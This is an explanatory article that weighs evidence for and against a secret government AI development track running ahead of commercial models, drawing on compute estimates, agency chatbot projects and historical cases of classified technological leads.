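# Government and military AI development alongside public models: evidence for and against a separate track

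## What is meant by a separate government track

A separate government track would be AI development under state or military control that runs in parallel with commercial products. Private companies make the best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and sell their models to both the public and governments. Some people believe that a separate track exists and is well ahead of anything on sale. Because governments keep much of their military and intelligence work secret, outsiders have to judge this belief from indirect evidence such as computing purchases, budgets, hiring and officials' behavior.

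A participant in an online forum popular with AI researchers wrote that people who work on AI mostly assume the big AI companies trained the smartest models in existence, while some people outside the field believe the US government has secret models that are smarter. The participant asked what the best evidence is either way, and what would be a sign that the situation had changed.

The main answers held that the companies were ahead of governments. One participant thought it very improbable that any government had independently built anything close to the companies' models, because computing on that scale is hard to hide, the necessary people are hard to hire, and spending a trillion dollars would attract notice. The participant added that the US government led in most high technology around 1960 or 1970 but has not for a long time. They said agencies might be ahead in a few narrow areas,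 such as small models for a particular military job, but doubted even that. They also thought it quite likely that officials can use company models that ordinary customers can't, though such access would not put the government ahead of the companies.

People who believe there is a separate track tend to argue from older technologies. In the pseudonymous online essay *Anthropic, Hegseth, and the Strange Politics of Control*, The AI Philosopher recalls a veteran who said the military was using high-definition video in the 1980s, and several officers who said public technology is years behind what the upper levels of defence have.

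### Five versions of the claim

The sceptic on the forum gave separate answers for a model that the government built, a narrow military tool, and a company's model that officials get on special terms. Dividing the matter a little further gives five claims:

1. A government has trained its own general-purpose model from scratch, and that model equals or beats the best ones the public can use.
2. Governments use company models that somebody has adapted for government work.
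3. Governments get company models before the public does, or get models that the public never will.
4. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have specialised AI, built for particular jobs, that is not a general-purpose model at all.
5. The state directs what the companies develop.

Several of these could be true at once. A person can accept that agencies run adapted company models and own good specialised tools, and still think it very unlikely that a state has secretly built a rival to Claude.

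### What a state-built model would require

Version 1 is the strongest claim, and probably what most people mean by secret government AI. For it to be true, a state's model would have to match the public frontier, meaning the most capable models that ordinary customers can use at the time. In mid-November 2026, those included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) compared when Astra came out. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a state model that matched it once would need successors to keep up. Training a model is not enough by itself, and several governments have done that openly. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) mentions Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, and Allam, from Saudi Arabia, as state-led models that their makers released for others to download.

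Building such a model starts with pretraining. The training software has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment in a vast body of text and other data, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the errors. Later stages build on the pretrained model. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), for instance, describes OpenAI's training of reasoning models as unlocking an ability in models that have already been pretrained. A government could avoid the expense of pretraining by downloading someone else's pretrained model and improving it, but the result would be an adapted model rather than an independent one.

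Researchers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of training data.

With one trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments, that comes to about 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A single chip would need close to 8,000 years, while 30,000 working together would need a little over three months. With cooling and other equipment, those 30,000 chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. These are round numbers to show the scale, not estimates for any actual model. Since chips differ, analysts often convert hardware into H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two.

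Version 1 needs a very large stock of chips, a building with enough power to run them, and staff who know how to train models at that scale. It probably also needs a series of earlier, weaker models on which those staff learned. The existence of hidden models would not by itself establish version 1. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* uses the term for models with dangerous capabilities that go unreported, unregistered or unlicensed, and names the major AI companies as one possible source.

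### Company models in government hands

Version 2 needs much less: a willing company, some fine-tuning, and a suitable network. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised body of data, usually with a small fraction of the computing used for pretraining. According to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, Anthropic's ordinary Claude might reject documents with classified markings, so the company adjusted Claude Gov, its version for national-security customers, to accept them. Claude Gov also handles some languages and dialects better.

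Such models typically run on a classified network, a government computer network cut off from the public internet and cleared for secret or top-secret information. The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. Putting a model on such a network takes substantial engineering. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft spent 18 months on its system for intelligence agencies, which included overhauling an existing supercomputer in Iowa. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which, according to Fortune (2026), provided the secure software and cloud it ran on.

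None of this makes the model itself better. Microsoft's system ran GPT-4, which paying ChatGPT customers had been using for a year. Agencies can end up behind the public. Many want to build their own software "wrappers" around the companies' chatbots, and Hindustan Times found that building them often leaves agencies far behind the latest public models.

Version 3 requires two things. One is an unreleased model (one that a company has trained and uses or tests but does not offer to the general public) that is better than the public ones. The other is an arrangement that lets a government use it. There is good support for the first. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, put the companies' undisclosed models about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and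 OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to the summary in Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees said that the next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research.

Government access to companies' unreleased models is uneven. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites a source who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-intelligence agency, was using a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. But the America First Policy Institute complains that officials often don't know what the companies' newest models can do. By that account, better secret models exist, and the government may not have them either.

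Officials' statements can leave it unclear whether they mean adapted models or early access. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wants "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or testing a model for security. Only access that other customers lack would support version 3.

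### Specialised systems and state direction

Version 4 concerns systems that do a particular job, such as transcribing intercepted speech or finding vehicles in satellite images. They can be small, and their advantage would come mostly from data that nobody else holds. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, asked companies in December 2023 to propose a new type of generative model for its own images. If such a tool works, it may well be ahead of every public system because no company sells a comparable one.

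Specialised work is also easier to put inside a special access programme, a US classified programme with tighter restrictions than ordinary secret or top-secret work. Even people with a top-secret clearance can't see its details unless they have been admitted to the programme. Officials could in principle put an independent state model inside one too, but the model would still need a large data centre, which is harder to hide.

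Version 5 would not need a second set of models. The companies would keep building them, and officials would use contracts, funding or legal powers to decide what to build or who may use the result. The forum post *Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI* describes a scenario in which every AI above a certain level of general intelligence ends up on such a tier, through a kind of nationalisation in which the leading companies become partners of the US government.

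Some recent events partly support version 5. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign persons from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company responded by cutting off all users, as the America First Policy Institute recounts. The department fully lifted the controls on Fable, the public version, by the end of the month. These controls restricted the distribution of finished models. An executive order of the same month set up voluntary early government access to new models and, Defense One noted, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Evidence for version 5 would need to show officials choosing what a company trains next.

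### How evidence slides from one version to another

Bajak's report for the Associated Press describes a contractor's use of generative AI in a 2019 operation called Sable Spear. Its headline, that American intelligence agencies were using generative AI three years before ChatGPT, suggests more support for a state-built model than the text provides. Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, collected and analysed unclassified data on the Chinese fentanyl trade, and used generative AI to write summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases. The operation found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce than analysis by humans alone, but these figures don't show how the tool compared with other AI of the time. Text generation was also not a secret in 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2.

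The same article describes Osiris, a CIA chatbot that thousands of analysts were using in 2024. The CIA developed it, but it used models from several commercial suppliers and worked with unclassified material. The article therefore contains evidence for both a specialised contractor's tool (version 4) and company models in an agency's own software (version 2). The CIA's chief technology officer declined to say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. The agency may have been doing more, but the refusal to answer is not evidence that it was.

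van Rijmenam, in *Unmasking the AI Secret*, retold the report as the story of American intelligence's "hidden advantage". The contractor, the unclassified data and the commercial models all dropped out. A reader who met only the retelling could reasonably come away believing version 1.

### Weighing evidence about a secret

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the evidence is considered by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

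The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax certain limits on military use of its models. Suppose someone initially gives version 1 a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the Pentagon would get into such a public fight with probability 10% if it had a better model of its own, and 40% if it didn't. All three probabilities are invented for the example. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, so the odds fall to 1 to 76 and the probability to about 1.3%.

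The AI Philosopher argues that government AI may be years ahead, but can't explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so angry at Anthropic. It then suggests that the quarrel may be a show to deceive a rival. Perhaps it was, but that doesn't make the quarrel evidence for secret AI. Suppose a government with secret AI is as likely to stage a quarrel as a government without it is to have a real one, with both probabilities at 40%. The ratio is then 1, and the quarrel isn't evidence either way. Anyone who claims that secret AI makes a quarrel *more* probable has to accept that peace with Anthropic would have counted against secret AI, because the probabilities of a quarrel and of no quarrel add up to one.

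The ratio also depends on the version being tested. Kosiba's wish for access to all the models is roughly what one would expect from an agency with no better models of its own, so it counts somewhat against version 1 and a little in favour of version 3. One can simply multiply the ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, so Van Rijmenam's article and Bajak's count as one piece, however many websites repeat it.

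As a working rule, a failure to find something counts as evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it. Let *d* be the probability that a search would have found the thing if it existed. Ignoring false alarms, an empty search has a likelihood ratio of 1 − *d*. Starting again from 5%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 0.5% if *d* = 0.9, but only to 4.8% if *d* = 0.05.

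How likely a secret project is to be discovered depends on who is looking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists ways a secret project's abilities might be revealed, including spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and hacking. It also notes that models used only internally are harder to monitor than those offered to outsiders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with an international agreement, including a group aimed at covert projects. An intelligence service could use several of these methods, while a member of the public mostly has to rely on leaks and public records.

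How strongly a failed search counts against a separate track also depends on what there is to find. An outsider can look for thirty thousand chips and their power supply. A small specialised model inside a special access programme may leave no trace beyond a few rooms, so failing to find one is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist. Early access to a company's model needs no new building, but people at the company know about it and may reveal it. A source told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos when Anthropic had not named the agency among the model's users, though one leak can't show how many similar arrangements remain secret.

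## How far ahead governments have secretly been in other technologies

People who believe in a separate track are right that British, American and Soviet agencies have all kept real discoveries secret, sometimes for more than a decade. How relevant these cases are to AI depends on what the agencies hid and how far ahead it put them.

An agency can keep a discovery secret for much longer than it stays ahead of outsiders. If it discovers something in 1970, outsiders discover it in 1976 and the agency opens its files in 1997, the agency kept the secret for 27 years but was ahead for only six.

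### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. Armed forces used huge amounts of key material, which was hard to manage. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis recalls that a wartime Bell Telephone report gave him the idea for a solution while he was working for the communications-security arm of GCHQ, Britain's electronic-intelligence agency. The report described a phone system in which the listener added noise to the line and subtracted it at his own end, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise even though the caller and listener shared no key. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a paper proving that text could in principle also be encoded without a shared key, provided the recipient took part in the encoding.

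Ellis left the practical version to others because his number theory was weak. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product, N. The sender turns a message M into the coded message

C = M^N mod N,

which is the remainder after dividing M^N by N. Decoding requires P and Q, and finding them from a large N is extremely hard. With P = 3 and Q = 11, for instance, N is 33 and the message 2 becomes 8. Someone who knows the two primes can work out that the decoding power is 17, and 8^17 mod 33 gives 2 again. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, but the method itself fits in a few lines.

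The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea in June 1976, about six and a half years after Ellis. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman circulated their version of Cocks's method, now called RSA, in April 1977, about three and a half years after Cocks. The gap was smaller for a third result, a way of agreeing on a key over an open line. GCHQ's Malcolm Williamson wrote it up in August 1976, and Diffie and Hellman published the same method that November, although Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

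GCHQ disclosed all this in December 1997. Ellis was describing his own agency's achievements, but his memory isn't the only evidence. GCHQ's director later published two of Ellis's papers from 1970, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie also accepted the claim.

GCHQ doesn't seem to have gained much from being first. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), the cryptographer Schneier judged that the agency never understood the significance of its discovery. Outsiders also found things GCHQ had missed. Ellis says nobody in the closed community anticipated the first published scheme based on the knapsack problem, a different mathematical puzzle, though such schemes turned out to be weak.

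### The Data Encryption Standard

In these cases, a company held the longest documented lead. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

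The real reason was a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. DES mixes the key into both messages with the same operation, written ⊕, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

Differential cryptanalysis compares how pairs of messages differ before and after encryption. Some differences appear more often than others, and with enough pairs the attacker can work out the key. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, says that he and his IBM colleagues knew the method by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. Even the best published version of the attack needs about 1.6 × 10^14 messages of the attacker's choosing, which he considers infeasible.

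Outsiders published some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and the method in 1990, so IBM was 14 to 16 years ahead. The ten developers Coppersmith names, including himself, kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because the technique worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if they had published it. The NSA presumably knew the method as well.

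The lead didn't extend to every attack. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found another one, linear cryptanalysis, that needs less text. DES resists it fairly well but could have been made stronger against it, and Coppersmith doesn't recall such protection being among the design criteria. The outsiders who suspected a back door had noticed something real about DES but explained it wrongly. People who look for secret AI in odd official behaviour can easily make the same mistake.

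### The Flame malware

In May 2012 researchers found Flame, spyware aimed at the Middle East. To pose as a Windows update, it needed a forged Microsoft signature. A digital signature covers a short fingerprint of a file rather than the file itself, and the forgers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old way of computing fingerprints. In this kind of attack, called a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker takes two files with different beginnings, one innocent and one malicious, and computes extra data that gives both the same fingerprint. A signature on the innocent file then works for the malicious one.

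Flame's makers used an unknown variant of this type of attack, one that Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, said "required world-class cryptanalysis". Stevens had made an attack of this type public in June 2009, and he first assumed that Flame's makers had used it. According to eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*, he thought it reasonable to assume that work on the variant had begun before June 2009.

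The size of this lead is hard to judge. A slide presentation, *Analyzing the MD5 Collision in Flame*, estimates that Flame's forgery was 10 to 100 times harder than one outside researchers carried out in 2008, and raises the question of whether Flame's makers had a faster algorithm or just more computers. They may have been a year or two ahead in execution, but outsiders already had the basic idea. Stevens could identify the variant only because investigators had a copy of the forged certificate. The variant might still be unknown if Flame's makers had used it more sparingly.

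### Laser guide stars

Moving air blurs the view from a telescope on the ground. Adaptive optics corrects this by measuring the distortion in the light of a bright star and bending a mirror to cancel it, hundreds of times a second. The astronomer Horace Babcock proposed the principle openly in 1953. Few objects have a bright enough star nearby, so natural stars allow full correction for visible light over less than 1% of the sky.

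In 1981 Julius Feinleib, who worked for a Massachusetts company, sent the Pentagon's research agency a classified proposal to make an artificial star with a laser. The military wanted sharp pictures of satellites and a way to aim laser weapons through the atmosphere. Robert Fugate's Air Force group tested the method in 1983. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), two French astronomers independently proposed it in the open literature in 1985, so the military had the idea about four years before it was public.

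The practical lead was longer. By May 1991, when the Pentagon declassified its results, Fugate's group had been ahead for more than seven years. Laird Thompson, an astronomer at the University of Illinois, had produced an artificial star in 1987, but it wasn't focused well enough to measure distortion. He then went two years without funding and was still working towards a measurement when the results were declassified. Nearly 400 people came to hear Fugate announce the work at an astronomy meeting, and the Air Force historian Duffner, in *Revolutionary Imaging*, describes them as stunned.

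The teams were small but well funded. Guide-star research became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme. SPIE's *Did adaptive optics end the Cold War?* describes the programme as offering multi-billion-dollar budgets. The Pentagon released the work partly because the Cold War was ending and partly because civilian scientists were about to spend public money repeating it.

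Sometimes a government is ahead because it owns the only instrument. American satellites built to detect secret nuclear tests picked up bursts of gamma rays from space, and by 1967 it was clear that the Soviet Union wasn't causing them. The military didn't allow publication until 1973.

### Two very large secrets

Unlike these projects, the Manhattan Project was close to the size of a modern AI company. In 1942 the US Army took charge of building an atomic bomb. It spent about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at the peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. The public learned of the project in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

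The Soviet government had known about the American atomic bomb project for years before the first American test in July 1945. It learned of the project mainly from spies, though the physicist Georgy Flerov also inferred that a secret project existed because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in physics journals. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so the American lead over its main rival was four years.

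The Soviet Union kept the details of Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons, secret for about 15 years. The Soviet leadership created it in the early 1970s, soon after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and presented it as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Its tens of thousands of employees worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they got a detailed account only when one of Biopreparat's directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

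These two programmes show that tens of thousands of people can work on something for years without the public finding out. It is much less clear that a programme of this size can stay hidden from a rival intelligence service.

| Case | Secret work | Public or rival equivalent | Lead | People and money | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6.5 years | One person, little beyond salary | GCHQ disclosed it in December 1997 |
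| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3.5 years | One person, little beyond salary | GCHQ disclosed it in December 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988–1990 | 14–16 years | Ten named IBM developers and some consultants; cost unknown | Outsiders rediscovered it; Coppersmith told the story in 1994 |
| Flame's MD5 attack | Probably before June 2009 | Similar attack, 2008–2009 | Unclear, perhaps none | Unknown | Researchers found the malware in 2012 |
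| Laser guide stars | Idea 1981, test 1983 | Idea 1985, no comparable test by 1991 | About 4 years for the idea, over 7 in practice | Small teams in a multi-billion-dollar programme | The Pentagon declassified it in May 1991 |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 | Soviet bomb, August 1949 | 4 years | About 125,000 people at peak; $2 billion | The United States used the bomb |
| Biopreparat | From the early 1970s | No open equivalent | Not measurable; hidden for about 15 years | Tens of thousands of people; cost uncertain | Pasechnik defected in 1989 |

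### Whether frontier AI is similar

The cryptographic discoveries needed very few people and almost no equipment. Guide stars needed lasers and telescopes, but these fitted on existing military sites. The state also had little competition. Ellis explains that professional cryptographers normally worked in closed communities because their results are most valuable when adversaries don't know them. Only the military was willing to pay for guide stars at any significant scale, and there was no commercial market for atomic bombs or weaponised anthrax.

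A state-built rival to the best public models (version 1) meets none of these conditions. It needs tens of thousands of chips. Private companies employ many of the people who know how to use those chips, and they sell the results to a huge market. The Manhattan Project shows that a state can hide a large project, but it had no commercial competitors to outbid or outpace.

Specialised military AI (version 4) fits the precedents much better. A small team with secret data could build a tool to recognise a particular submarine's sound, for example, and the state would be its only customer. The DES case is closer to version 3, because a company had first-hand knowledge that the public lacked.

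The cryptographic cases might carry over to version 1 in one respect. A small team could discover a much more efficient way to train models. If training took a hundredth of the computation, the 30,000 chips of the earlier example would fall to 300, which would fit in an ordinary server room. This can't be ruled out, but the team would have to find something that all the companies had missed, whereas Ellis had hardly any competition outside the agencies when he had his idea. New training methods also usually need testing at scale before anyone can trust them.

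### Does government still lead?

Research spending broadly supports the forum sceptic's view that the US government lost its general lead in technology decades ago. In 1964 the federal government funded 67% of American research and development and business funded 31%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) from NCSES, the government's centre for science statistics. Business overtook the government in 1980, and by 2022 business funded 75% and the federal government 18%.

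The federal share of research funding was still about 52% in 1974, when IBM's team was working on DES. It was about 46% in 1982, when the guide-star work began, and 28% when researchers found Flame. Most of the American precedents therefore come from a time when the government paid for about half or more of all research.

Although the federal share has shrunk, federal funding for basic and applied research grew from an average of $24 billion a year in the 1960s to $85 billion in 2022, in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES. The government remains the largest funder of basic research, with 40.6% of the total in 2024, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. But business funding has grown much faster. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) estimates that in 2024 business provided $592 billion for R&D and the federal government $148 billion, in 2017 dollars. To be secretly ahead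 in a commercial field, the government would have to get better results from far less money or concentrate its spending unusually heavily on that field.

These figures cover all research rather than computing alone, and an average can hide an exception. Cryptography gives some support to the case against the sceptic, because it shows that a government can be years ahead in a narrow subject while outside experts believe they are at the frontier. The documented leads did not last decades, though. GCHQ's lasted six and a half years at most, and the lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted 16. If Flame is a fair guide, the leads also shrank as an academic field grew up outside the agencies. Nor does cryptography show that a government can get years ahead in general computing, where the leader needs factories and data centres as well as mathematicians.

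### Secrets that never came out

The table includes only secrets that were eventually revealed. If agencies have kept other leads completely hidden, governments' record of getting ahead in secret is stronger than the table shows.

There are hints of other secret advances in cryptography. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Admiral Bobby Inman, as director of the NSA, claimed that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody had verified this claim by the time of GCHQ's disclosure. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a textbook, recounts that Adi Shamir, one of the researchers who published differential cryptanalysis, challenged Coppersmith to say that he had since found no stronger attack on DES. Coppersmith chose not to answer, but this is weak evidence at best because he might have stayed silent whether or not he had found one.

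The measured leads are probably also too short. A lead can be measured only once outsiders catch up, so any lead they haven't closed is left out. Recent secrets are the most likely to be missing. The guide-star work took ten years to come out, IBM's account of DES about twenty, and Ellis's first paper almost twenty-eight. A secret AI project that started in 2022 wouldn't have reached the archives by 2026, so the lack of declassified documents about one is very weak evidence that none exists.

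Another bias works in the opposite direction, because historians write less about secret projects that produced nothing useful, and agencies have little reason to publicise them. Nobody knows how many classified research programmes ended up behind the open literature, so we can't use a list of famous successes to estimate how likely a given programme is to succeed.

### A starting estimate

A better comparison for version 1 is the set of technologies that business has led since about 1980, such as microprocessors, mobile phones and web search. Suppose there are ten of them, and that no government is publicly known to have secretly matched the best commercial product in any. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never been seen to happen, is

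(cases found + 1) / (cases examined + 2).

With none found in ten technologies, the rule gives 1/12, or about 8%. With none found in twenty, it would give about 5%. The rule assumes that every such secret would have come out. If only half would have, the estimates roughly double, to 17% and 9%.

These numbers are rough, and for version 1 they are probably too high. Laplace's rule starts at 50% before looking at any case, which is high for a claim like this one. A frontier model also needs more equipment than most items on the list, and has to be replaced every few months to keep up. About 5% seems a reasonable starting point, and anything from 2% to 10% is defensible. The evidence on computing, money and people can then raise or lower it.

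The starting estimate for version 4 should be far higher, because small groups working for a state, with data or instruments nobody else had, have repeatedly got several years ahead of the public. It is more likely than not that some agency today has at least one specialised AI system that outsiders couldn't match.

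## AI that the US government has built for itself

American agencies have built image-recognition systems, software that helps run spy satellites, several chatbots and some small language models. A few of the specialised systems may be better than anything on sale, but the general models are not. The military's chatbots seem to have run on models made by companies, and AuroraGPT, the best-known language model that a US government laboratory has trained from scratch, is years behind the public frontier.

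### Maven and Sentient

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software search drone footage for vehicles, people and other objects. Maven is specialised military AI (version 4), but companies did much of the work. Google was one of them until 2018, when it left after a damaging internal fight, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over the image-recognition work in 2023. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which also carries the name, shows detections from many sensors on one map and helps officers choose targets.

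Much less is public about Sentient, which belongs to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that builds and runs American spy satellites. The NRO called Sentient an ongoing research and development programme in documents from 2012 that it declassified in 2019. Other NRO documents date its initial development to between 2013 and 2016. The dates aren't fully consistent, but some work must have begun by 2012, a decade before ChatGPT.

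The NRO says Sentient's main purpose is to combine complicated data from many sources faster than people can. In a 2019 description quoted by The Black Vault, the journalist Sarah Scoles wrote that it takes in all sorts of data, makes sense of the past and present, and points satellites at what it predicts will be most interesting next.

Documents released in 2022 under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request government records, show that Sentient picked out an object less than ten metres long that didn't match the usual appearance of aircraft. The Black Vault, a website that collects such documents, presents this as an ability to detect UFOs. A more ordinary explanation is that the software compares satellite data with known types of aircraft and flags anything that doesn't match.

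How Sentient works, and how often it is right, remains largely secret. Outsiders can't tell whether the NRO was ahead of public AI research in 2012 or simply had satellites that nobody else had.

### Why a narrow lead doesn't carry over

People typically build an image recogniser by labelling the vehicles in thousands of pictures and training a model until it reproduces their labels. The finished model can find the same kinds of object in new pictures, but it can't write a program or translate a letter, and training it on more drone footage won't change that. A general-purpose model gets its breadth from pretraining on text about almost everything, so an agency with the world's best aerial pictures has little head start in building one.

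Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory near Chicago, has had much better results with its weather model than with its language models. The weather model, AERIS, comes in sizes up to 80 billion parameters and was trained on global weather records for 1979 to 2018. Sam Foreman, who helps lead model training at Argonne, says in *AuroraGPT* (2025), his slides on both kinds of model, that AERIS beats a leading conventional forecasting system and is competitive with Google DeepMind's GenCast. Argonne trained AERIS and its language models on the same supercomputer, Aurora, but the language models fall far short of Google's.

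General models have gaps too. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026), Andrew Markoff, a former Marine who co-founded the start-up Smack Technologies, argues that models like Claude can't do the detailed calculations of time and space that a large air operation needs. He has a competing product to sell, but a purpose-built planner could plausibly do these calculations better.

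Proof that Sentient was ten years ahead of every public system would hardly change the case for a secret rival to Claude. A government would want a tool like Sentient whether or not it had a general model, so the likelihood ratio for version 1 is close to 1.

### The services' own chatbots

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024. Some 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used it. It ran on customised versions of publicly available models, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force never said which models, though they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Because NIPRGPT used existing models, it has no separate model size to compare with theirs.

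The Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over concerns about security and data handling, and some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting money on something they already sold. The Air Force shut it down on 31 December 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models, starting with Gemini. Users lost their chat histories, and DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force hadn't provided a tool for exporting their work.

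The Army's CamoGPT has lasted longer. According to the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, development began in autumn 2023, soldiers first used it in spring 2024, and it reached 75,000 users. It could process classified data on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. If CamoGPT counts, Scientific American was not quite right to describe Claude as, until recently, the only large language model publicly known to operate in the Pentagon's classified environment.

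DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) describes CamoGPT as drawing on Army doctrine and training materials, but doesn't give its size or name an underlying model. The Army appears to have used an existing model, because only about six months passed between the start of development and first use. That is plenty of time to connect a downloaded model to Army documents, but very little to gather the data, chips and staff for pretraining.

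In 2025 the Army opened a separate service, the Enterprise LLM Workspace, which offers more than 23 models from industry. Its supplier, Ask Sage, has a five-year contract worth up to $49 million, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. CamoGPT then became a research project again, which the Army uses to test software agents. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that CamoGPT had caught on because the Army had no general AI platform at the time.

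The Pentagon is also retiring GAMECHANGER, its own search engine for more than 50,000 policy documents, and moving the data into GenAI.mil, according to its digital and AI office, the CDAO. In each case, an agency built a tool when its staff had no approved commercial product, then closed it or reduced its role once they had one. A military with a better model of its own might still keep it from ordinary staff, so these cases are stronger evidence about the Pentagon's everyday tools than about its most secret ones.

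### AuroraGPT

Argonne's plans for language models were much more ambitious than its results so far. An early report, TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all*, described a model with one trillion parameters. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes a planned series of models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. In December 2025, Foreman presented a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, and another with 2 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens.

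Foreman describes the AuroraGPT project as training models "entirely from scratch" on public data. The team used the design of Meta's Llama 3 but resized its inner layers to suit Aurora's chips. Meta's trained parameters wouldn't fit the resized layers, so Argonne had to pretrain its own. AuroraGPT is therefore an independent state model with a borrowed design, rather than an adapted version of Llama 3.

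The earlier rule of thumb gives the computing for the larger model:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

OpenAI used nearly four times as much for GPT-3 in 2020.

Intel, which made Aurora's chips, has used the machine to train a separate family of models called Mula. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest model has 220 billion parameters but was trained on only 100 billion fragments of text, because the team wanted to show that the software worked at that size. Most of the Mula models use only some of their parameters for each fragment, and the rule of thumb counts only those.

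| Model | Parameters in use | Fragments of text | Approximate FLOP | Fraction of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1/1,200 |
| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1/1,200 |
| Mula-7B | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1/3,200 |
| Mula-220B | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 1/17,000 |

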